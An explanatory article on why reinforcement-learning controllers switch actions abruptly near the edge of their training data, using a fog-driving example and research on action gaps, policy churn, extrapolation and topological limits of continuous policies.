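# Abrupt action switching in reinforcement-learning policies near the edge of their training data

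## What is an abrupt action switch?

An abrupt action switch is a large change in a learned controller's action caused by a small change in its input. For example, a driverless car might hold its speed as fog thickens, then brake hard when the fog becomes slightly thicker. The switch may be right, since a car should stop once fog is dense enough. But the car may also brake at a density where continuing would have been much better. Such mistakes are most likely in conditions the controller rarely encountered during training.

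These controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

### States, actions and values

A reinforcement-learning problem consists of an environment (a road, a game, a robot's body and the floor under it) and an agent that acts in it. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as the car's position, its speed and the density of the fog. The *action* is what the agent does next. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In most reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the agent repeatedly observes the state, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The algorithm adjusts the policy based on many such steps.

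The agent usually receives an *observation*, such as a camera image, rather than the state itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes each observation as updating the agent's internal state, which the policy then uses to choose an action. The policy's input can therefore drift because the state changes, as when the fog thickens, or because only the observation changes, as when dirt builds up on the lens. Many papers still write the policy simply as a function of the state.

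Reward scores a single step, so an agent that maximized only its immediate reward would do badly at tasks that require patience. A better basis for choosing is the *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. Later rewards usually count for less, multiplied by a discount factor γ a little below 1 for each step of delay. The Q-value also depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterwards. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it relative to a policy, which the agent follows after taking a once. The optimal Q-value assumes that the agent takes the best possible actions after a.

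The *action gap* is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state. It can understate the loss from a mistake. In an example from Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with an even chance of landing permanently in a bad state, or abstain for a reward of 0. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε, which is the loss from eating cake once and abstaining ever after. A policy that eats at every opportunity loses ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1. A controller that picks the wrong action throughout some range of states resembles this policy, because the next state will often lie in the same range.

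### The training distribution and its edge

The *training distribution* is the collection of situations the agent met in training, weighted by how often it met them. For a policy that no longer changes, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines it exactly as the proportion of time the policy spends in each state as the number of episodes (runs from a starting state to an end) goes to infinity. During training the policy changes, and the distribution changes with it. The agent produces its own data, so as it improves it produces less and less about the situations it now avoids. The training score does not correct this because, as Weltevrede and colleagues point out, a policy that acts optimally in every state along the optimal policy's path already earns the maximum on its training task, whatever it would do elsewhere.

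Training data on a state can be scarce or missing for different reasons. Some states are rare, and the agent met them only once in many thousands of steps. Others are reachable but never visited. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training environment has a non-zero probability of ending there. For example, a driving simulator might allow a car to stop sideways across two lanes in fog, even though no policy did so during training. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions in training can lead to. If the simulator never makes fog denser than 4 on some scale, the car cannot reach a state with fog at 5. Weltevrede and colleagues use a grid world with a new background colour, which the agent cannot change. Witty and colleagues use Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man in which the player fills in line segments, and start the agent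 on a board with one segment already filled.

Witty and colleagues define these categories a little differently. They count a state as visited, or as reachable, only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, which groups very rare states with unvisited ones. That seems reasonable, since an agent learns about as much from one visit in ten million steps as from none. They also point out that a tester who has the finished agent and its training environment, but no training logs, cannot know whether the agent visited a given state during training unless that state is unreachable.

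"Unreachable" situations are those the training environment cannot produce, though they may still occur in the real world, as fog of density 5 can on a real road. They can also be very similar to situations the policy was trained on. The simulator cannot produce fog of density 4.1, for example, but that is almost the same input as density 4. The *edge of the training distribution* includes both the situations that training rarely reached and those just beyond them, whatever the reason data is scarce.

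### A car in fog

Let x be the density of the fog. Training covers x from 0 to 4, and the car has two actions, "continue" and "brake". Suppose the true value of "continue" is 8 − (x − 2), which falls steadily as the fog thickens, and the true value of "brake" is 4 at every density. These numbers are invented to keep the example simple.

| Fog density x | True value of "continue" | True value of "brake" | Action gap | Better action |
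|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | continue |
| 4 (end of training data) | 6 | 4 | 2 | continue |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | continue |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | neither |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | brake |

At the end of the training data, "continue" is still better by 2. The car should change actions at x = 6, which is two units beyond the data.

A policy that takes whichever action has the highest value divides the fog scale into stretches. An *action region* is a connected set of states in which the policy chooses the same action, and the *switching boundary* is the surface between two such regions. The boundary is a point on a single scale, a curve when the variables are fog and speed, and a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions when the input is a camera image. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, uses "action region" for all the states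 that share an action, even if they form several pieces, and counts the pieces separately, but the mathematics is otherwise the same. Pokou proves that every state off the boundary has a neighbourhood in which the action is constant, so such a policy changes action only at its boundaries. If the optimal action values are continuous, the action gap of the optimal policy is zero on its boundary.

A correct switch changes the behaviour sharply but loses no value, because both actions are worth the same at the switching point. At x = 6 the car goes from cruising to braking, and both are worth 4. A car that brakes slightly early, at 5.9, loses 0.1. A learned policy has no such guarantee, because it compares estimated values. The estimates are equal at its switching point, but the true values there can differ by any amount.

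### How each kind of policy jumps

In the fog example, only the output changes abruptly. As x goes from 5.99 to 6.01, the value of "continue" falls from 4.01 to 3.99, which puts it below 4 and changes the chosen action. A deep Q-network, the design that Witty and colleagues study, works the same way. A neural network estimates a value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Even if the estimates vary smoothly, the chosen action stays the same within each region of inputs and switches abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

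Other policies output a probability for each action. The usual formula, softmax, makes the probability of action a proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)), where λ controls how strongly the policy favours the higher score. These probabilities cannot jump if the scores do not. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) establishes that the output of the softmax function changes by at most half the change in the scores fed into it. But λ multiplies those scores, so a large λ makes the probabilities change very fast. With λ = 1, the probability of "continue" is 88% at x = 4, 50% at x = 6 and 12% at x = 8. With λ = 10, it falls from 88% to 12% between x = 5.8 and x = 6.2. An agent that draws its action at random from these probabilities may brake at one moment and continue at the next, even if the fog does not change. If the deployed system takes the most probable action instead, it still switches abruptly from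 "continue" to "brake" at x = 6.

Robots and vehicles often need a number, such as a steering angle, where a game needs a choice from a menu. A standard neural network that outputs the number directly is a continuous function of its input, as Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe, and a continuous function cannot jump. It can be extremely steep. The measure of steepness is the *Lipschitz constant*, which He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, define as the smallest L for which

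‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Here f is the policy and the double bars measure distance. If the brake pedal goes from 0 (released) to 1 (fully down) while fog density goes from 5.99 to 6.01, L is at least 1/0.02 = 50. A true jump has no finite L, because the difference in output stays put while the difference in input shrinks to zero. For a car whose fog sensor errs by 0.05, though, the steep policy and the jumping one are the same thing in practice. The constant also depends on the units, so "50" means little until someone says 50 of what.

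Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute the rapid shaking of many learned controllers to this kind of oversensitivity. They distinguish the global constant, which holds for all inputs, from local constants, each of which holds in some neighbourhood. The local constants are the informative ones for switching. A policy can vary gently everywhere except in one narrow strip, and the global constant reflects only the steepest place, so it doesn't show where that strip is.

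Zou and colleagues built a policy that outputs numerical actions but can still switch abruptly between them. Its network produces several candidate actions as a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves), and the controller takes the centre of the curve with the largest weight. The centres and weights vary continuously with the input, but the output jumps when a different curve has the largest weight. They designed the policy to jump for tasks such as passing an obstacle on one side or the other, where no continuous policy can be safe from every starting point.

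### Correct, misplaced and spurious switches

A *correct switch* is a change of action at the point where the true values change which action is best. In the fog example, it is the change at x = 6. Such jumps are normal in optimal behaviour, and they also appear when the task varies between runs. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, report that small changes in the reward or dynamics tend to change the optimal policy slightly, but occasionally change it abruptly. They present this as an observation from practice and acknowledge that exceptions can be constructed.

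A *misplaced switch* is a change that the true values call for, but that happens at the wrong place. Suppose the car brakes at x = 4.5. It loses 1.5 at once and keeps losing smaller and smaller amounts until the fog reaches 6. If it instead brakes only at x = 8, its behaviour doesn't change at 6, but the loss grows from there to 2 and disappears when the car brakes. In the late case the abrupt change improves the behaviour, so an observer who watches only for sudden changes will look for the harm in the wrong place.

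A *spurious switch* is a change of action that should not occur anywhere. Suppose the car correctly starts braking at x = 6 but chooses "continue" again from 9 to 10. Continuing is worth 1 at x = 9 and 0 at x = 10, while braking is worth 4, so the loss is between 3 and 4. The switch adds a region that the correct policy does not have, which raises Pokou's fragmentation index, the average number of connected pieces per action, from 1 to 1.5 over the range from 0 to 10.

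The extra region in this example is clearly an error, because the advantage of "continue" is 6 − x, which falls throughout and crosses zero once. Pokou recalls classical results showing that when states have a natural order and the advantage of one action over another only rises or only falls along it, some optimal policy also moves in only one direction. Many tasks have no such order, and their optimal policies may contain legitimate islands where a different action is best. Distinguishing spurious switches from correct ones in these tasks requires the true action values, which people rarely have outside invented examples.

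### What it is not

An abrupt switch occurs when the input to a finished policy changes while the policy's parameters stay fixed. This differs from an unstable training run, where the parameters keep changing and the same state therefore gets different actions at different times. It also differs from a deliberate attack, where someone searches for the most damaging input, because ordinary drift in the input is enough to cause an abrupt switch.

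In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish capability failures, where an agent's skills do not carry over outside the training distribution, from *goal misgeneralization*, where the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. For example, an agent trained to reach a coin that was always in the same place may, once someone moves the coin, run the level skilfully to the wrong spot. Braking at x = 4.5 serves no such rival goal, so misplaced and spurious switches are usually capability failures.

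The distinction affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of how its actions affect the world. Improving the model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's representation of reward is systematically wrong, the improvement also lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. The two failures can also coincide. For example, a car might cross a switching boundary into a region where it drives competently but to the wrong exit.

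## Why are switching boundaries badly placed where training data are rare?

A switching boundary is misplaced only if errors in the estimated action values are large enough to change their order, and the action gap determines how large the errors must be. Training usually keeps them below that size where data are plentiful. At the edge of the training distribution, the errors grow, and the agent collects little experience that would reduce them.

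### How large an error must be to change the action

Suppose the best action in some state is truly worth 6 and the second-best 4, so the action gap is 2. Suppose also that every estimate is within e of the truth. In the worst case the estimate for the best action is too low by e and the estimate for the other is too high by e, which narrows the estimated gap to 2 − 2e. As long as e is below 1, the best action still has the highest estimate. In general, for the best action a\* and any other action a in state s,

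Q̂(s, a\*) − Q̂(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) − 2e ≥ g(s) − 2e

where Q̂ is the estimated value, Q the true one and g(s) the action gap. If g(s) is larger than 2e, the right-hand side is positive and the policy chooses the correct action.

Pokou's Boundary Stability Theorem proves this for a whole policy. It assumes a single error bound e for every state and action, and concludes that the chosen action can differ from the optimal one only in states where the gap is 2e or less. In the fog example, the gap is the distance between x and 6, so an e of 0.5 allows mistakes only between x = 5 and x = 7. This band is wider when the two actions' values stay close together, which makes the boundary hard to place even with good data. If the value of "continue" fell by only 0.1 per unit of fog, the same e would allow mistakes up to ten units on either side of the boundary.

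The theorem identifies where a change is possible but not certain. If both estimates are too high by 3, for example, their order stays the same. A bigger problem is that nobody knows e for a real agent. Developers can compare estimates with the rewards the agent later collected, but only in states it visited, and the theorem requires a bound that covers every state. But Pokou's proof works on one state at a time, so it also holds with a separate bound e(s) for each state. This bound is small where data are plentiful and can become large at the edge of the data.

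### Three fits to the same data

In the fog example, the training data run from x = 0 to x = 4. Suppose three training runs all correctly estimate the value of "brake" as 4, and each fits a straight line to the value of "continue". All three lines pass through the true value of 8 at x = 2, but they fall at slightly different rates. The estimated value of "continue" at density x is 8 − m(x − 2), where m is the rate at which the line falls, so it equals the value of "brake" at x = 2 + 4/m.

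| Fitted slope m | Estimate of "continue" at x = 4 | Error at x = 4 | Switches to "brake" at | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 | x = 7 | "continue" from 6 to 7 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 | x = 6 | none |
| 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 | x = 5.33 | "brake" from 5.33 to 6 |

Inside the training range, no line is off by more than 0.4 and the gap is never below 2, so the 2e condition guarantees the right action. Beyond that range, each additional unit of fog adds 0.2 to the error of each of the two inaccurate lines and shrinks the gap by 1. The steep line's error equals the gap at a fog level of 5.33.

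All three cars drive identically in training and earn the same reward, so the training score can't be used to tell them apart. Placing the switch within 0.1 of the right point would require a slope within about 2.5% of the true value, which means an error of at most about 0.05 at x = 4. The car needs far less accuracy than that to choose correctly throughout its training data.

Real training runs can differ in a similar way. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies in which runs with similar final returns (total rewards) behaved differently, and note that such runs can also fail differently. They prove a counterpart of the 2e condition for softmax policies. If two runs' estimates in a state differ by at most D for every action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities (a measure of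 how much two distributions differ) is at most 2λD, where λ is the softmax factor from earlier. When λ is large, this bound allows almost any difference. At x = 6, the lines with slopes 0.8 and 1.2 give "continue" estimates of 4.8 and 3.2. With λ = 1, the two cars continue with probabilities of 69% and 31%. With λ = 10, one almost always continues and the other almost always brakes.

Hussing and colleagues then built an algorithm that makes a policy more random in states where two value networks from the same run disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by around half. We would expect this if disagreement about values causes the difference in behaviour. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because added randomness moves every policy towards a uniform choice of actions, which would make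 runs more alike whatever the cause. Their measure also averages over states that the trained policies visit, so it mostly leaves out the edge of the training data, where the three cars differ.

### Rare states get little correction

A deep Q-network learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It averages this loss over transitions (single steps of experience) sampled from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. How strongly a state affects the network therefore depends on how often it appears in the buffer.

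Suppose one transition in 100,000 comes from dense fog, and the estimate there is off by 2. That error adds 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the average squared loss. An error of 0.01 in all the other states adds 10⁻⁴, two and a half times as much, so training can reduce the loss more by improving estimates that are already accurate. A typical agent for Atari games stores a million transitions and samples 32 of them uniformly for each update. Its buffer would hold about ten transitions from dense fog, and it would sample one about every 3,000 updates. Some methods replay surprising transitions more often, which partly offsets this.

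The loss also measures errors in value, whereas the boundary depends on the order of the values. An error of 0.4 adds the same amount to the loss whether the gap between the action values is 5 or 0.1, but it can change the action only when the gap is 0.1. All of this follows from the definition of the loss. The claim that boundaries in rare states end up further from their correct positions is an inference, and checking it directly would require the true action values in those states.

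Another possible explanation is that the network's output can bend less finely where data are rare. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea in networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into *linear regions*, and its output is a linear function of the input within each one. A policy can choose the same action across many linear regions, so they differ from action regions, but their density shows how finely the output can bend. If this explanation is right, training should produce small linear regions around the states that a policy visits often and leave large ones elsewhere.

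Cohan and colleagues trained policies for four simulated walking and swimming robots, using 18 network shapes and five random seeds for each. They measured the density of linear regions along a path by dividing the number of regions crossed by the path's length and the number of neurons. During training, this density rose by only about 50% along the final policy's paths. It fell slightly along paths produced by random actions and ended in the same range. The networks were about as capable of bending in places the trained policy avoids as in places it visits, so a shortage of linear regions probably doesn't explain the misplaced boundaries there. However, the test does not reach very far from the training data, because an untrained policy also acts more or less at random and the agents had probably visited many of those states early on.

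### Updates elsewhere move the boundary

If an agent stored its values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action, an update would change one entry and leave the rest alone. In a neural network all states share the same weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value*, define *churn* as the change that an update causes in the network's outputs for inputs that were not in the batch. For a small update on action a in state s, the change in the estimate for another state s̄ and action ā is approximately

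η · ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a) · δ

where η is the step size, δ is the amount by which the target exceeds the estimate, and each ∇Q lists how sensitive an estimate is to each weight. The two estimates move together to the extent that they depend on the same weights.

The straight line in the fog example has only two weights, its height at x = 2 and its slope. According to the formula, an update at density x changes the estimate at density x̄ by ηδ(1 + (x − 2)(x̄ − 2)). An update at x = 4 therefore changes the estimate at x = 6 by 1.8 times as much as the estimate at x = 4. Suppose the line is exactly right and one noisy target raises it by 0.1 at x = 4. The estimate at x = 6 then rises by 0.18, and the switch moves from 6 to 6.19, even though the car has never driven in fog that thick.

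*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of states in which a single update changed the highest-valued action, using two agents on 15 Atari games with three seeds per game. The action changed in about 9% of states per update for DoubleDQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. The paper also reports a survey of more than 50 practitioners, whose median estimate was that a 10% change would take 1,000 updates. In Pong, the action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the score had stopped improving. If training had stopped one update earlier, the finished policy would therefore have chosen a different action in several percent of the sampled states.

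Schaul and colleagues then tried to isolate the cause of churn. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then changed one component at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data, and also when they replaced the moving targets with returns the agent had actually obtained. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network that just a linear function remained to be learned. They propose that churn requires both noisy updates and a flexible network, in which every update can affect every state. An algorithm that artificially lowers the values of inferior actions also reduced churn by widening the action gaps, as expected from the 2e condition.

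These measurements show that boundaries move during training, but not that they move more in rare states, because the states came from the replay buffer and the agent had visited all of them. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Schaul and colleagues tracked every state separately in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Other things being equal, the action changed more often in states that the agent updated more often. Well after the agent had mastered the game, most of the changes were in states where the true action gap is zero, so the choice makes no difference.

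A policy that rarely changes its action in a state can still be wrong there. A wrong change of action in a common state soon produces experience that corrects it, but in a rare state the wrong action may last for thousands of updates. Schaul and colleagues connect churn with an earlier finding called the tandem effect, which suggests that such correction matters. In one version of the tandem experiment, a copy of a high-performing agent went on training with data from the original, frozen policy. The copy could become unstable and even collapse, although the data came from good play, because it never acted in the environment and so gathered no data about its own mistakes.

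Churn is also useful, because an agent whose policy keeps changing visits a wider range of states. In many games, DoubleDQN still learned well after Schaul and colleagues removed its random exploratory actions. But in most games, its performance collapsed when they also made it act with an older copy of its network that changed only every 120,000 frames.

Tang and Berseth later found churn beyond Q-networks, in three widely used methods that train a separate policy network (PPO, TD3 and SAC). They argue that errors compound because churn in the values misdirects the policy's updates, and churn in the policy distorts the targets for the values. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy, but only on states in the current batch, so the policy can exceed the limit elsewhere without any sign in training. When Tang and Berseth added a penalty on changes outside the batch, churn fell and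 returns rose in most tasks, so at least some of the churn had been harmful. However, they applied the penalty to states from the agent's stored experience, so the effect of churn on states that are rare or missing there is still inferred from the fact that all states share the network's weights.

### Dangerous states drop out of the data

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly an agent stops producing data about states it has learned to avoid. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. A human watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every move into the zone, then a classifier trained to imitate the human took over. The agent received a penalty for each attempt to enter the zone.

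At first, about one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and the rate had fallen to around one in 100,000. The human needed about four hours to label 120 examples at the initial rate. Saunders and colleagues calculate that labeling the same number at the later rate would have taken 110 days.

The agent did not retain what it had learned. After it had mastered the game, its policy's probability of taking the catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues switched off random action choice and continued learning in turn to find out which was responsible.

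| How the agent chose actions | Network weights | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | still learning | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | still learning | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | frozen | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | frozen | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, but freezing its weights did, with or without randomness. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the zone, it gets almost no new data about the penalty, and updates from ordinary play gradually shift the policy until it tries the zone again. A comparison agent received the penalty but was not blocked after the human's shift ended. It kept causing catastrophes at a low rate for the same reason, even though the penalty was larger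 than anything it could earn in a whole episode.

The zero in the last row is reassuring about that particular frozen policy in ordinary play. But the probability varies between one in a billion and nearly one in three, so the safety of a finished policy depends partly on when training happened to stop. These measurements cover both the loss of data and the forgetting, but only in one simple game with an artificial danger. It is harder to say how much forgetting a more complicated task would produce.

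### Untried actions can look too good

The target in Q-learning includes the value of the best next action, which the agent takes to be the maximum of its own estimates. The maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 5, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 5 three times out of four, so the average maximum is 4.5. With 18 actions, the full set in Atari games, it is almost exactly 5. These inflated targets raise the estimates for earlier states.

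An agent corrects an overestimated action value when it tries the action and receives less than it predicted. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will therefore correct any overestimate large enough to make an action rank first. The overestimates that remain are too small to change its behaviour anywhere in the training data.

Suppose the car also overestimates the value of "brake" as 5 instead of 4. The steep line gives "continue" a value of 5.6 at x = 4, so the car still prefers "continue" at every density up to 4 and has little reason to try braking and discover the mistake. Just outside the data, the two errors combine. The steep line falls to 5 at x = 4.5, so the car brakes there, although continuing is actually better by 1.5. With the steep line alone, it would have waited until x = 5.33 to brake.

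DoubleDQN and several later algorithms correct for overestimation, but these corrections do not supply the missing experience. To work around the problem, Hussing and colleagues' algorithm measures disagreement only over actions that the current policy is likely to take. A search over all actions could select one that the network had never seen, for which its estimates would be meaningless. The upward bias follows from simple arithmetic, but how far it moves a trained agent's boundaries is again an inference.

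### What a network predicts beyond its data

Outside the training data, a network's estimates depend on how it extrapolates. The straight lines in the fog example are a reasonable model for a small ReLU network. Such a network has a finite number of linear regions, so any straight path away from the data eventually enters its last region, where the output follows a straight line. Two networks that fit the data almost equally well can extrapolate with different slopes, as the three cars do.

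Networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images may behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for a squared-error loss is the average of the training targets. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, with several loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers. It differs from the common view that predictions become erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, which would imply frequent spurious switches far from the data.

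This is good evidence against the idea that networks always extrapolate erratically. But it comes from prediction tasks with fixed training data, so it is less certain that the values or policies of reinforcement-learning agents behave the same way. Even if they do, a predictable estimate can still put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the car's training data are spread evenly over densities from 0 to 4. The average value of "continue" is then 8 and the average value of "brake" is 4. If both estimates move towards these averages in thicker fog, the estimate for "continue" stays higher and the car never brakes. The true value of continuing is 2 lower than that of braking at x = 8, and 4 lower at x = 10.

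More data would not necessarily remove the problem. If training covers both actions evenly from 0 to 7, the car can learn to brake at 6. But the average value of "continue" over that range is 6.5, which is still above 4. As the estimates drift back towards their averages beyond x = 7, the car would eventually stop braking and drive on into thicker fog.

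## When does a good policy have to switch abruptly?

Some switching boundaries are mistakes, but a good policy needs others. A car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road should steer left if it is already a little to the left, and right if it is a little to the right. The steering angles in between point it at the obstacle, so smoothing out the switch would cause a collision. Keeping the switch is also risky, because sensor noise near the boundary can make the controller alternate between left and right until the car hits the obstacle.

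### Why steering smoothly fails

Let y be the car's starting distance from the centre line, positive to the left, and let the obstacle extend 0.5 m to each side of the line. Suppose the policy is continuous and the car's motion responds continuously to its actions. Then the car's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle is a continuous function of y. A car that starts well to the left passes at more than 0.5 m, and a car that starts well to the right passes at less than −0.5 m. A continuous function that takes both values also takes every value between them, so some starting positions end in a collision.

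The colliding strip can be very narrow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car moves sideways away from the line at k times its current distance per second and reaches the obstacle after one second. Its distance from the line grows by a factor of eᵏ in that time, so it collides from any start within 0.5e⁻ᵏ metres of the line.

| Steepness k | Starts that collide | Share of a road 4 m wide |
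|---|---|---|
| 2 | within 68 mm of the line | 3.4% |
| 4 | within 9.2 mm | 0.46% |
| 8 | within 0.17 mm | 0.008% |

A steeper policy narrows the strip but never removes it, and a training penalty that smooths the policy widens it. A continuous policy can avoid the collision only by always passing on the same side. If that side is the left, a car that starts well to the right has to cross in front of the obstacle.

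In-between actions can also leave an agent stuck. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tests an agent that can walk to any of several symmetrically placed goals. Midway between goals, a policy that outputs a single bell curve barely moved, because the opposite directions averaged out. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, set off towards different goals from the same point. According to the paper, this advantage shrinks where only one action is best.

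### What the two theorems prove

Zou and colleagues extend this argument to states with any number of dimensions. They call a set of states *contractible* if every loop in it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the safe region, which differs from the usual definition in topology. An open patch of floor is contractible, but a ring of floor around a pillar is not, because a loop around the pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pillar.

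Suppose a robot starts at every point of such a ring, and all the robots follow the same continuous policy. Neighbouring robots stay close together, so the robots always form a closed loop. If none of them hits the pillar, the loop never crosses it. If they all reach a goal region that is an open patch of floor, the loop can then shrink to a point there. But a loop that surrounds the pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing it, so at least one robot must collide or fail to arrive. This is their infeasibility theorem: if the starting states are non-contractible and the goal is contractible, no continuous policy is safe and successful from every start.

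Zou and colleagues' suboptimality theorem covers tasks where the starts do not surround the obstacle but the best paths pass it on both sides. In such a task, the best path from one start goes left and the best path from another goes right. Joining these two paths across the goal region and between the two starts makes a loop that encloses the obstacle. They prove that the paths of a safe continuous policy never contain such a loop, so no continuous policy can reproduce the best behaviour.

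Both proofs assume that the action depends only on the current state, and that the policy and the dynamics have finite Lipschitz constants. They also require every run to stay safe and to be in the goal region at the same fixed time. The proofs therefore don't cover a controller that jumps or remembers its earlier choice.

In the driving tasks of Zou and colleagues, the starting positions lie side by side in front of the obstacle rather than around it, so only the suboptimality theorem applies. They call collisions inevitable for continuous policies in these tasks. That seems too strong, because a continuous policy that always passes on the left would be safe if the road leaves enough room. Collisions are inevitable for a continuous policy that tries to pass on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others.

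Control theorists knew of this kind of obstruction well before it appeared in work on reinforcement learning. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) restates the general result that, in a bounded region with obstacles, no smooth control rule can bring a system to a target from every starting point and keep it there. Rotations cause the same problem even without obstacles, because an object half a turn away from its target orientation can turn either way. *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (Kussaba, Figueredo et al., 2017) shows that no continuous controller can steer a rigid body to a chosen position and orientation from every start.

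A jump can be unavoidable even before a controller chooses a movement. *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026) describes a planner that rotates every problem into a standard frame, which requires a second axis perpendicular to the direction of travel. No continuous rule can choose this axis for every direction, because of the hairy ball theorem, which says that the hair on a sphere can't be combed flat everywhere without a break. The planner's input therefore jumps at some direction of travel.

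### Collisions within a centimetre of the centre line

Zou and colleagues tested their argument on two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car had to get around a stationary obstacle and return to its lane. In the other, a second vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, and the car had to pass ahead of it or let it go first. They compared their mixture policy, which can jump between two candidate actions, with continuous policies trained by SAC and its variant DSAC.

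All the policies learned sensible behaviour away from the boundary. They steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side, and in the crossing task they accelerated when ahead and slowed down when behind. Near the boundary, the continuous policies chose intermediate actions, so at the obstacle they drove almost straight on.

The researchers then started the car at +0.01 m, 0 and −0.01 m from the centre line. Across these starts, the mixture policy switched abruptly from passing the obstacle on one side to passing it on the other. DSAC changed its steering smoothly, which led to collisions. The unsafe strip was less than a centimetre across, close to the width in the k = 4 row of the invented example.

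In the usual evaluation, which used a limited number of random starts, the mixture policy and DSAC earned similarly high returns, and both appeared to satisfy the safety constraint. Zou and colleagues point out that random starts almost never land in the unsafe strip, which they suggest is why earlier studies missed the problem. In the invented example with k = 8, a test with 100 random starts would find no collision 99% of the time.

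A continuous network can come as close as desired to the best average score on a task that needs a jump. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, prove a result of this kind and test it on pension fund withdrawals, where the optimal withdrawal jumps between its allowed extremes. As the network and its training sample grow, the best network's score approaches the true optimum, provided that the optimal policy reaches its jump points with probability zero. Under this condition, the score can converge even if the network's action at the jump stays wrong. That error may be harmless for a pension fund, but a car that takes the wrong action in the remaining strip of states around the jump will crash.

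Zou and colleagues also ran a warehouse robot, the Geekplus M200, at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started at the sides but hit it when it started in the centre. With the mixture policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. The trials confirm that the collision can happen outside simulation, but they do not measure how often.

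A flexible network could imitate a jump by becoming extremely steep, so the researchers limited the mixture policy's network to a Lipschitz constant of 1, which caps its steepness. The switch then comes from choosing between the two candidate actions. The usual training objective for such policies also tends to keep one good action and drop the other, so they added a term that favours covering both and reduced its weight to zero during training. They acknowledge that a mixture of bell curves cannot represent every distribution of actions. Diffusion models are more flexible, but finding their most probable action takes much more computation.

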